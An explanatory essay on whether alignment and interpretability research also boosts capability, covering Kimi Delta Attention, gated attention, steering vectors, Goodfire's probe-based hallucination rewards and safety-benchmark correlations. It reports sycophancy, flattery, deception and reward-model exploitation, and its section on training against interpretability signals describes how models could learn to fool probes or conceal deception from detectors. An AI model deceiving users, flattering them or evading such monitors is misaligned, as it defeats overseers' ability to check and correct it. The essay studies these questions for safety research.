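Few developers adopted H3 or Hyena unchanged. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap to attention. According to the survey, the remaining limitation was that all these designs used the same update rule regardless of the token. In Mamba, the best-known successor, what the model keeps in memory depends on the text.

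The tests have stayed in use longer than the designs. *Zoology* (2023) introduced a harder version called multi-query associative recall (MQAR). The model reads letter-number pairs such as A1, C3, B0, M8, G5 and E4, then must recall the numbers paired with several of the letters, such as 0 for B and 5 for G. Researchers designing new kinds of attention still run MQAR routinely. *MDN* (2026) calls it "highly predictive of language modeling performance", and *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) combines it with a long-range induction-head test.

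The best evidence that such tests matter at scale comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Its paper *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size table of numbers, S. In its simplest form, each new token adds its key and value to the table, so old entries interfere with new ones. If a text first sets A to 1 and later sets it to 5, a query for A returns 1 + 5 = 6 instead of 5.

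KDA first fades the old table, then corrects it:

S ← α · S
S ← S + β · k · (v − kᵀS)

The term kᵀS is the value the table currently returns for this key, so the second line writes only the difference between that value and the new one. In the example, with no fading and β = 1, the table returns 1 and the correct value is 5, so KDA writes 4 and the next query returns 5. An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, uses a single fading rate for the whole table in each head, while KDA has a separate rate for each of the table's 128 rows, so a head can keep some information for a whole document and drop other information within a few tokens.

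*Kimi Linear* begins with three toy tests on two-layer models: associative recall (MQAR), reversing a random sequence, and tracking items added to and removed from several stacks. KDA had the highest accuracy at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, KDA also reached full accuracy on recall and reversal in about a third as many training steps as Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-2 scored zero on all three tests at 1,024 tokens.

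After using toy tests as a first filter, the Kimi team compared full language models trained with equal computing budgets. The best mix had three KDA layers for every layer of ordinary attention, with a validation perplexity of 5.65, against 5.77 for attention alone and 5.82 when only one layer in sixteen was ordinary attention. Some full attention has to stay, as it did in the best H3 models, because a fixed-size table can't reliably return an exact token from far back. The team then trained a 48-billion-parameter model that did better than an all-attention model on every task they evaluated. It used up to 75% less memory for keys and values, because three layers in four no longer store a growing list of them, and it generated text up to 6 times as fast with a million tokens of context.

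Another developer has since compared the two delta designs in its own training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points and scores on a test of broad academic knowledge by 5 points. The developer adopted KDA in the same three-to-one ratio.

A model that uses KDA has also come close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses KDA in 69 of its 93 layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, placing third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. In its announcement, Kimi (2026) reported an overall improvement in training efficiency of about 2.5 times over the previous model. That figure includes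 the effects of several other changes to the architecture, data and training, so KDA's contribution can't be determined from it.

Alignment research deserves at most part of the credit for this. The delta rule is much older than language models, and linear attention and forgetting gates also came from ordinary machine-learning research. The induction-head work helped persuade people that recall was worth testing, and a later version of those tests helped show that one version of KDA's update was better than its rivals. Even that contribution is hard to isolate, because a fixed-size memory is obviously weak at recall and architecture researchers might well have tested for it anyway.

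Interpretability researchers have since started to study the hybrids. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave models a short dictionary, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. Earlier work had mostly credited retrieval to the few ordinary attention layers, but Zeng and colleagues found that the linear layers just before them build the query. They took the output of one block of linear layers while the model processed a question about one key and inserted it while the model processed a question about another. In 97% to 99% of cases, the model then answered the first question instead of the second, although the dictionary and wording were unchanged. They also moved such a block from one company's model into another's without retraining either, and retrieval accuracy recovered to between 92% and 94%.

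Zeng and colleagues suggest that developers could use results like these to identify which linear layers they can safely remove or redesign. That would be the purest example of the knowledge reading, but the suggestion has not yet produced a better model.

### Attention sinks and gated attention

A separate line of analysis began when researchers noticed that many attention heads give most of their weight to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens carry no useful information. The researchers who named these tokens attention sinks in 2023 wanted to run models efficiently on very long streams of text, so this wasn't alignment work.

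One explanation is that the weights in the formula above must add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by multiplying the head's output by a gate, a number the model computes from the current token. When the gate is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever its weights went. Models with suitable gates, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, showed no attention sinks. The paper attributes the improvement both to the gates being close to 0 much of the time and to their letting the layer compute things that a purely linear step could not.

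Leading open models now use gated attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ordinary attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 have output gates, and Kimi K3 also has gated attention layers. The gain from any one gate can be tiny. When the Kimi team removed the output gate from Kimi Linear, validation perplexity rose only from 5.65 to 5.67. Swapping in a different kind of gate raised it to 5.81.

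Here, a finding about a model's internal activity led to a design change that reached models near the frontier. This is stronger evidence that interpretability in general can improve models than it is that alignment research does.

### Steering models towards better reasoning

Other findings can improve a model that already exists. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it runs:

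new activity = old activity + c · v

The direction v might stand for a behaviour such as politeness, and c sets how strongly to push. A common way to find v is to record the model's activity on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't, then subtract one average from the other. Some alignment researchers developed steering to change what a model does without retraining it, hoping eventually to control its values. Other researchers have since used steering to improve reasoning.

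*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers that use interpretability to change models. In one, Venhoff and colleagues found a vector for backtracking, which is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding the vector makes a model correct itself more often. Liu and colleagues varied the steering strength to push a model more or less towards careful reasoning on each problem.

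In one result from the survey, Sinii and colleagues trained a steering vector directly and found that it matched the reasoning performance of a model whose weights had all been adjusted by reinforcement learning. In a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096 activation values at each position, even a separate vector for every layer requires training only 131,072 numbers, less than 0.002% of the weights.

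Nobody got a better model than reinforcement learning already produced, though. Sinii and colleagues got an equally good one by changing much less, but they found their vectors by training, not by studying how the model reasons. Their result matters more for what it implies about reinforcement learning, because if so small a change is enough, most of the ability was probably in the model beforehand. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reaches that conclusion from several studies, including one in which a very small add-on to each layer also induced reasoning. Hu, Gu and colleagues argue that base models already have the basic abilities and learn through training when to use them. That agrees with the finding that a trained model's choices at about 4% of positions produced most of its gain.

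Hu and colleagues report that steering works best after the model has finished setting up the problem, and that steering too strongly can return the model to its original behaviour. These experiments bear on the technique reading, since a tool for controlling behaviour also controlled competence. They show that steering can draw out more of what a model can already do, but there is no public evidence that a leading developer uses steering vectors to make its products reason better.

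### Making models cheaper to run

Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, matter more than others for finding facts in a long text. They are related to induction heads, which also look something up earlier in the text. A transformer's KV cache normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token for every head. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes several studies that keep the full cache only for retrieval heads and give the other heads a cache of fixed length.

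A layer with 32 heads reading a text of 100,000 tokens has a full cache of 3.2 million entries. If 8 of the heads are retrieval heads and the other 24 need only the latest 1,000 tokens, the cache shrinks to 824,000 entries, about 26% of its full size. Researchers find the retrieval heads by tracing which parts of the model carry out the lookup, so the saving depends on knowing what those heads do.

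Layer skipping requires less knowledge of how the model works. Each layer adds to the model's internal state. Men and colleagues compared that state before and after each layer, and considered removing the layers that barely changed it. Other researchers have applied the same idea to experts, which are specialised sub-networks in large models. A model uses only a few of its experts for each token.

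Developers often shrink a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes it somewhat less accurate. Mixed-precision compression can reduce this loss by using more bits for the layers where compression does the most damage. If 2 of 32 equally large layers keep 16 bits per weight and the other 30 get 4, the average is 4.75 bits, and the model is less than a third of its original size. Researchers have identified the sensitive layers by how strongly their activity shifts or by their unusually large weights.

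All of these methods involve looking inside a model, and the survey counts them all as interpretability. But it labels the method of every approach it lists for skipping layers, experts or neurons as "Magnitude Analysis", which means ranking components by the size of some quantity, such as an activation, a weight or a routing score. A developer can learn from such a ranking that layer 20 changes little without learning what it computes.

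The difference matters a great deal for alignment, which is often concerned with rare behaviour. A layer that does nothing on ordinary text might still affect whether the model deceives its user on one input in a thousand. Averages can mislead even about capability. When Zeng and colleagues cut the last 8 of 32 layers from a Qwen model, it kept 94% of its ability to look things up in the prompt but only 47% of its performance on tests of general knowledge. The survey also describes a small set of "super experts" whose removal ruins a model's logical reasoning, and a study in which changing very few neurons badly damaged general language ability.

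Engineers would probably have found many of these savings without interpretability research, since checking which parts of a system do least is normal engineering. These cases are therefore weak evidence that skill at aligning models helps make them more capable. Retrieval heads are better evidence, because someone had to find out what the heads were for.

The table sets out the cases.

| Finding | Was alignment the motive? | What people built on it | Measured gain | Did it reach leading models? |
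|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes, at Anthropic | H3 and Hyena | H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, against 24.0 for the best earlier state-space model; Hyena matched a transformer with 20% less computing | Not in their original form |
| Weak recall in models with fixed-size memory | Only through the earlier induction-head work | KDA, tested on MQAR | Up to 75% less cache memory and 6 times the speed at a million tokens | Yes, in Kimi K3 |
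| Attention sinks | No | Gated attention | Perplexity of 5.65 with the gate and 5.67 without it in Kimi Linear | Yes, in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 |
| Directions that control reasoning | For some of the early steering work | Trained steering vectors | Equal to full reinforcement learning, with far fewer trained numbers | No public evidence |
| Retrieval heads | Mostly not | Shorter caches for other heads | About 74% less memory in the worked example above | No public evidence |
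| Layers that change little or compress badly | No | Layer skipping and mixed precision | Smaller models with little loss on average | No public evidence |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architecture of their best models, so the last column is mostly about open ones.

### Do such gains last?

Many alignment researchers doubt that interpretability has done much for capability. They say that hardly any of the new designs papers credit to it have survived in the best models once developers scaled them up. H3 is a good example, and people were still citing it as a warning after the field had moved on to other architectures. The doubters often appeal to the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods given more computing power eventually beat designs that rely on human insight. The few structural changes that did last, such as layer normalisation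 and better ways of encoding a token's position, came mostly from people who weren't doing interpretability in the alignment researchers' sense.

The linguist and AI researcher Christopher Potts says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models. Potts also notes that as early as 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method of analysing an image classifier to build a better one. Potts adds that long study of attention, including attention sinks, has led to many basic improvements. Much of that analysis was informal, but Potts counts it as interpretability.

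Potts argues, against the Bitter Lesson, that a design informed by interpretability need not be full of special-purpose structure. For example, early transformers gave each position in a text its own fixed code, which worked poorly for long texts. Researchers studied how models used these codes and found schemes that scaled much better, which helped make today's very long contexts possible. Adding computing power to the old scheme would not have been enough.

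The disagreement is largely about what counts as interpretability. Potts is plainly right if the term includes every careful study of how a network behaves, but most of that work was never alignment research, so it provides little evidence about whether alignment research is dual-use. If interpretability means reverse-engineering a model's computations, as Olsson and colleagues tried to do, it has led to few improvements, and H3 is one of the main ones.

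The claim that nothing lasts has weakened since Potts wrote in August 2025, two months before *Kimi Linear* came out. A design that its developers screened with recall tests now handles most of the attention in a model that was within a few points of the best in the world when Moonshot released it. Doubters can fairly reply that interpretability contributed part of a test and none of the mechanism.

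Another reason not to expect a steady flow of such gains is that the models developers most want to improve are the hardest to study in detail. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* warns that tracing a behaviour to particular components takes a prohibitive amount of computation in models with more than 100 billion parameters, so most analyses use coarser methods or approximations. The survey also says that steering and editing often have unpredictable side effects on other tasks. Some researchers now use internal signals as a training reward instead, which has its own risks.

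None of these cases comes close to establishing the strong claim, which is about findings that improve alignment. Nobody has shown that the discovery of induction heads made any model better aligned. It may have contributed slightly to capability with no measurable gain in alignment so far, the reverse of what its discoverers hoped for. Some alignment researchers worry that general findings about how transformers work may help capability first, because many more people work on capability and improving a model's scores is easier than improving its values. They would prefer interpretability researchers to concentrate on how models represent goals and values.

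Potts is optimistic about the long run but says that interpretability "has not really come close" to making AI safer, and that most safety gains have come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and building robust software around the model. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the hidden instructions, without tracing it to any particular part of the network. Potts advises the field to get more concrete wins in improving models and to "diversify away from AI safety".

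## What changes when interpretability is used to train a model?

In the cases so far, researchers used what they learned from looking inside a model to change a design or the way a finished model runs. A newer approach uses measurements from inside the model to decide what to reward during training. The most fully documented attempt targets hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

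Hallucinations are hard to train away because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of judgements, and each factual claim takes work to check. A program can check a sum instantly, but checking a date in a biography takes a person or a second model with web search. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used a signal from inside the model that is easier to obtain. The paper comes from Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability research and tools. Earlier studies had found that a model's internal activity often indicates that a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently, and a probe can detect this.

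### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The team worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions in fields such as biography, law and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It found 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. The team then asked Gemma to deal with its own unsupported claims, and Gemini graded those attempts too. On these labels the team trained four probes:

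1. One marks which words in an answer make up a checkable claim.
2. One estimates the chance that the claim is false.
3. One grades retractions, in which the model withdraws the claim.
4. One grades corrections, in which the model replaces the claim with the right fact.

Suppose Gemma writes that a chemist was born in 1871. The first probe marks the year, and the second puts the chance that it is false at 85%. The team treated anything above 70% as a likely hallucination, so the model now gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim. It replies that it is not sure of the year of birth, and the retraction probe puts the chance that this resolves the problem at 80%. The reward is a product:

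reward = legible × specific × probe score

The original Gemma scores each of the first two as either 0 or 1. The reply above earns 0.8, while a vague remark that some details may be wrong earns 0 because it does not name the year. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the team added an adjustable weight during reinforcement learning that pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

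During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. If they read the learning model directly, it could raise its reward without writing better text, by changing its internal activity so that the probes no longer detected a problem. With a frozen copy, only the text can change the reward. The learning model also receives just one number for each attempt, which gives it far less information about the probe than a detailed correction signal passed back through the probe would. It could still find text that misleads the probes, much as a model trained with RLHF can exploit its reward model, so the team also had Gemini check the results against the web.

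### How much the training achieved

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma on 999 questions held out of training. The reduction had three sources.

| Source | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve what the model writes next | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual false claims, net of any harm | 13 |

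Only the 10 points come from the trained model alone. The rest depends on a system that runs alongside it. The probes monitor each answer, the model writes 32 possible replies to each flagged claim, and the system inserts the reply with the highest probe score. Correcting an error early keeps later sentences from building on it, and may also make the model more careful in general.

Much of that benefit needs no reinforcement learning. Goodfire's own announcement of the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting replies from the untrained Gemma already gave 24.9 points of the second kind. With monitoring and inserted replies, the untrained model did about as well overall as the trained model did when its replies were left out of the text, which was a 31% cut in hallucinations. So probes used only as monitors could deliver roughly half of the headline figure.

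The monitors also caught only 56% of the false claims in the trained model's answers. Of the claims they caught, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it properly corrected or retracted a little under a third of all false claims.

Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. Reading the probes cost about $3,800, or some 90 times less per rewarded attempt. The comparison leaves out the cost of the labels, for which Gemini checked the 5 million claims in batches of ten, twice each, in about a million calls. A developer pays for the labels once and can then use the probes for any number of training steps, so the saving grows with the length of training.

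Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If it consistently labeled some kind of falsehood as fact, the probes would have learned that error and the evaluation would have counted it as a success. The team checked the labels by hand to guard against this.

Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed. The largest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on a test of broad academic knowledge, while a test of school mathematics rose from 72.3 to 73.0. Gemma scored much lower in the team's test set-up than in Google's, with 23.3 on a harder mathematics test where Google reported 83.8, so the team may have missed changes in the model's best performance. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so it had not simply learned to say less.

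### Alignment, capability or both?

When Prasad and colleagues showed the original Gemma its own unsupported claims and told it that a grader had flagged them, it kept the claim 39% of the time, retracted it 13% of the time and tried to correct it 48% of the time. Only about 15% of the corrections were right, so Gemma supplied the true fact for about 7% of its false claims. It mostly did not know the answer, and a reward computed from its own activity does not contain the facts it lacks. Gemma did have a sign that the claim was doubtful. Teaching it to act on that sign is mainly an alignment gain, because users want to know when a model is guessing.

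The gain also came from elicitation, since the probes could use Gemma's internal activity to rank its replies better than Gemma could when asked. In one comparison, untrained Gemma wrote 256 replies to each flagged claim. Either the probes or Gemma itself, grading each reply from 1 to 10, then picked the best one. The probes' picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use information it represents internally. People make things up online and ask models to write fiction, so training may leave the model uncertain whether a given task calls for the truth. Post-training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking facts was too slow. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may come before the part that states it, and the two may be poorly connected. The first two are failures to learn what people want.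 The third is closer to a missing ability, and repairing it would improve the model even if it was already answering as accurately as it could.

Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, has listed reducing hallucinations among techniques that help alignment and bring a small, bounded gain in capability. The benchmarks don't show even that gain. If they are the test of general capability, this result is a plausible counterexample to the strong claim that every alignment gain is also a capability gain, though capability did rise if the test is accuracy in long factual answers. Prasad and colleagues called hallucinations a testing ground for any behaviour that takes a lot of work to verify, and they hope to apply the method next to flattery and to needlessly long code and reasoning. Shortening a model's reasoning without losing accuracy would make it cheaper to run, which is a commercial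 gain with little to do with alignment.

Other researchers have already used similar designs to make models more capable. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a generator model to write practice problems for other models. A useful problem is neither trivial nor too hard for the model that will learn from it, but checking this by having a model attempt each problem is slow. The paper replaces those attempts with a probe on a frozen reference model. Invalid problems get no reward, and the probe ranks the valid ones. According to the paper, a probe that classifies well can still be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to every problem the generator currently writes.

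*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) tests whether a small probe on a model's own activity can predict how likely the model is to pass an automatic check, in models of up to 120 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning works better when it compares each result with what was expected. If a model had a 90% chance of solving a problem and solves it, the difference is 0.1 and training should change the model little. If the chance was 20%, the difference is 0.8 and training should change it more. Developers can train a second network as large as the model to make these predictions, and the probe would replace that network. The reward still comes from the automatic check.

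These two papers support the technique reading, on which a method built to steer one behaviour also works on others. They don't show that the methods came from alignment research. Probes are older than modern alignment research, and many RLHF reward models compute the reward from a network's last internal layer.

### What Goodfire wants to build

Goodfire describes feature rewards as the first demonstration of a larger programme, which McGrath set out in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is learning from each example during training, and to choose which of those things it should keep.

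McGrath gives the example of mathematics solutions written in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each training update into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features that people can label. In this example, the update strengthens features related to both arithmetic and pirates. Deleting the pirate part doesn't work for long, because the data still favours pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. McGrath concludes that methods should not fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. They should instead change what the training favours, as the frozen copy does by making truthful text the easiest way to earn reward.

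Much of this is about alignment, and in McGrath's most ambitious version a language model with written principles would watch every update and decide what the model being trained should take from it. But McGrath also makes claims about capability, predicting that models will learn more from fewer examples and that computing power will bring "a dramatically better return to scale." McGrath writes that Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence. If intentional design works as its proponents hope, it will be much clearer evidence for the knowledge reading than induction heads were, because seeing what an example teaches would help both to remove flattery and to speed up the learning of mathematics. So far the public evidence consists mainly of the hallucination result and work on training data.

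Goodfire has a strong commercial interest in the programme. It had just raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation when McGrath and Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, gave the interview in Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Balsam said the smallest deals were in the seven-figure range, with customers in fields such as finance, government and the life sciences who want to adapt a model to their needs. McGrath said that Goodfire holds back some results, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they might be dangerous.

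In February, McGrath thought it highly unlikely that leading AI companies would be among Goodfire's main customers. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience. He says this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, and Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down. OpenAI says its researchers will use the findings for safety improvements, but a fault found while debugging a training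 run can hold back capability as easily as alignment.

### Does training on a signal spoil it as a check?

Many alignment researchers want to keep interpretability out of training. They would train a model on its behaviour, then look inside it for problems that behaviour might hide, such as deception. This works only if the inspection is independent of the training. Once training has rewarded a model for looking good to a detector, a clean reading could mean either that the problem has gone or that the detector can no longer find it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* traces this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz later called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique". In February 2026, critics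 raised the objection against Goodfire. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, for example, argued that training on any such tool eventually degrades it.

Goodfire agrees that the naive version fails, but defends the frozen-copy version partly on empirical grounds. The probes, trained on the original Gemma, picked good replies just as well when the team ran them on the trained model's activity. In the interview, McGrath said that when the team trained too hard, the model became incoherent before the probes stopped working. This is good evidence for one behaviour in one fairly small model after 360 training steps, but weak evidence about deception, where a model might have more to gain from avoiding detection. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test in which training against a deception detector produced honest models under some conditions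 and concealment under others.

McGrath's essay also proposes that developers use interpretability tools that take little compute during training, when every step has to be fast, and keep slower, more thorough tools for a final inspection. McGrath calls this hypothetical and says its main weakness is that today's most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent things, so a model that evaded one tool might evade others. McGrath would not use the techniques in training a frontier model yet, and Balsam would not currently use them to make a model less deceptive.

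In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended research into this kind of training, though not its immediate use. Nanda argues that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that researchers have to measure whether internal signals are a worse stand-in than behaviour. Nanda also questions how much there is to lose, since nobody yet has a lie detector reliable enough for an important safety check. A critic replied below the post that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because developers will adopt any technique that improves their products unless somebody has already shown that it damages safety checks.

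Nanda guesses that using internal signals purely to improve capability, for instance to make a model write tidier code, would harm later inspection less than using them to make a model safe. If that is right, a developer could use interpretability to improve capability with fairly little of that harm, but using it to improve alignment would make that alignment harder to verify. For a safety researcher, a method that raised capability and made alignment harder to confirm would be worse than one whose only drawback was raising capability as a side effect.

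### Using internal signals to choose the data

Developers can also use internal signals to choose a model's training data before training begins. Because the model isn't trained on the probe's score, training puts less pressure on it to mislead the probe. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a 2025 example by Newman and colleagues. They had a model generate answers, kept those that agreed with its internal signals of truthfulness, and used them for post-training, which reduced hallucinations.

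Other researchers look for harm in data that appears harmless. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal representations of a candidate dataset and add that average to the activity of a model that has not trained on it. The model's answers can then show biases and safety problems that the data would have caused, before any training on it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used probes to identify the training examples that had led a model to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Removing those examples and retraining made the behaviour much less common.

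A later project makes it unusually easy to separate alignment from capability, because the researchers could change a fully open model's training data and measure both. Ai2, a research institute, publishes the data, intermediate versions and training recipes of its Olmo models. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* introduced a way to use a set of preferred and rejected answers to forecast which behaviours training will strengthen. According to Ai2, preference training had made Olmo more capable in general but also more likely to help with harmful requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not, and tested changes meant to fix it while keeping the capability gains. The method also revealed a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and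 kill the fish, a change nobody would have tested for.

The capability gain in that case came from the original preference training, and Goodfire's work aimed to remove a side effect. The same kind of knowledge can also be used to improve capabilities. *From Insight to Action* (2026) takes a small sample of examples of a task and finds the internal features that are active in most of them, typically using a threshold of 80%. It then intervenes on those features to find the ones that matter for the task, and uses them to select training data. *Follow the Features* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a dataset already known to produce models that follow instructions well, identifies the most important features, and keeps only the examples that activate them, aiming to get most of the benefit from less data. Both methods need only a way to tell which features a good training example activates,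 not a theory of what makes a model honest or safe.

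## Do safety scores rise with capability scores?

Individual findings, such as those on induction heads or feature rewards, can show that alignment and capability overlap, but they give little idea of how often. Researchers can also compare many finished models to check whether the ones that do well on safety tests are simply the ones that do well on everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), many of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made the first systematic comparison of this kind in *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress, as when a company trains a larger model and advertises its higher truthfulness score as a safety improvement.

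### How the comparison works

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They started with the models' results on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread. The capability score is the weighted sum of the 12 results that separates the models most, which they found with principal component analysis. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' benchmark results. A Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B, a much larger model, scored 4.85.

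They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n models with no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The table shows five invented models, with 5 as the best rank.

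| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. They reversed the scores on any test where a low score is good, so a higher score always means a safer model. A negative correlation means that models tend to get less safe as they get more capable.

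### Which safety tests track capability?

| What the test covers | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
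| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Weaponization risk | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The calibration rows show the correlation with accuracy on a test of broad academic knowledge, not with the capability score. Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measure capability.

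Ren and colleagues classified the first two tests as alignment tests. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers in a way designed to match human preferences. For comparison with the 78.7% correlation, Ren and colleagues noted that two capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. They concluded that the preference tests are close to being capability benchmarks themselves.

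A benchmark usually correlates better with a combined score than with another single benchmark, so that comparison is slightly uneven. If the capability score explains 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, a typical benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 84%. MT-Bench's correlation is a little below that and Chatbot Arena's is well below it, so people's votes probably depend on something besides capability. Still, much of what people reward when they vote is competence, which supports the definitional reading of the dual-use claim.

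TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and a model that knows more facts avoids more of them. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Safety researchers use both because they suit experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully judge. A high correlation with capability scores is unsurprising for tests like these, and it doesn't show whether a particular method of oversight also makes models more capable.

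Whether calibration scores improve with capability depends on the metric. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Suppose one model gets 60% of its answers right and always reports 60% confidence, while another gets 90% right and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so each has an RMS calibration error of 0. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate.

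The negative figures also need to be interpreted separately. Weaponization risk is negatively correlated with capability almost by construction, since the test measures dangerous knowledge and Ren and colleagues counted knowing less as safer. The sycophancy result is more informative. More capable models were more likely to repeat back the answer the user seemed to want, and the trend was nearly as strong (−65.6%) in models that had only been pretrained. Scaling up alone would make this problem worse, so work that reduces it can't just be relabeled capability research.

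### What the correlation can't show

All these figures compare different models. The claim that alignment research is dual-use is about how applying an alignment finding changes a single model, and a correlation across models can fail to show that effect at all.

Suppose the five invented models have safety scores of 45, 40, 55, 70 and 65. If a new safety method adds 10 points to each, the ranking stays the same and the correlation is still 0.8. The correlation would also be 0.8 if the method raised or lowered every model's capability score by five points, so researchers can't use it to tell whether C, the change in capability, is positive, zero or negative. To find C, they have to test the same model before and after applying the method.

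A low or negative correlation also doesn't guarantee that safety research won't add capability. Sycophancy gets worse with capability across models, yet reducing it can raise a mathematics score, as with the invented chatbot that accepted users' wrong suggestions. If a funder supported only research whose safety tests have a low correlation with capability, the projects could still differ widely in how much capability they add, because the funder would have screened only the tests.

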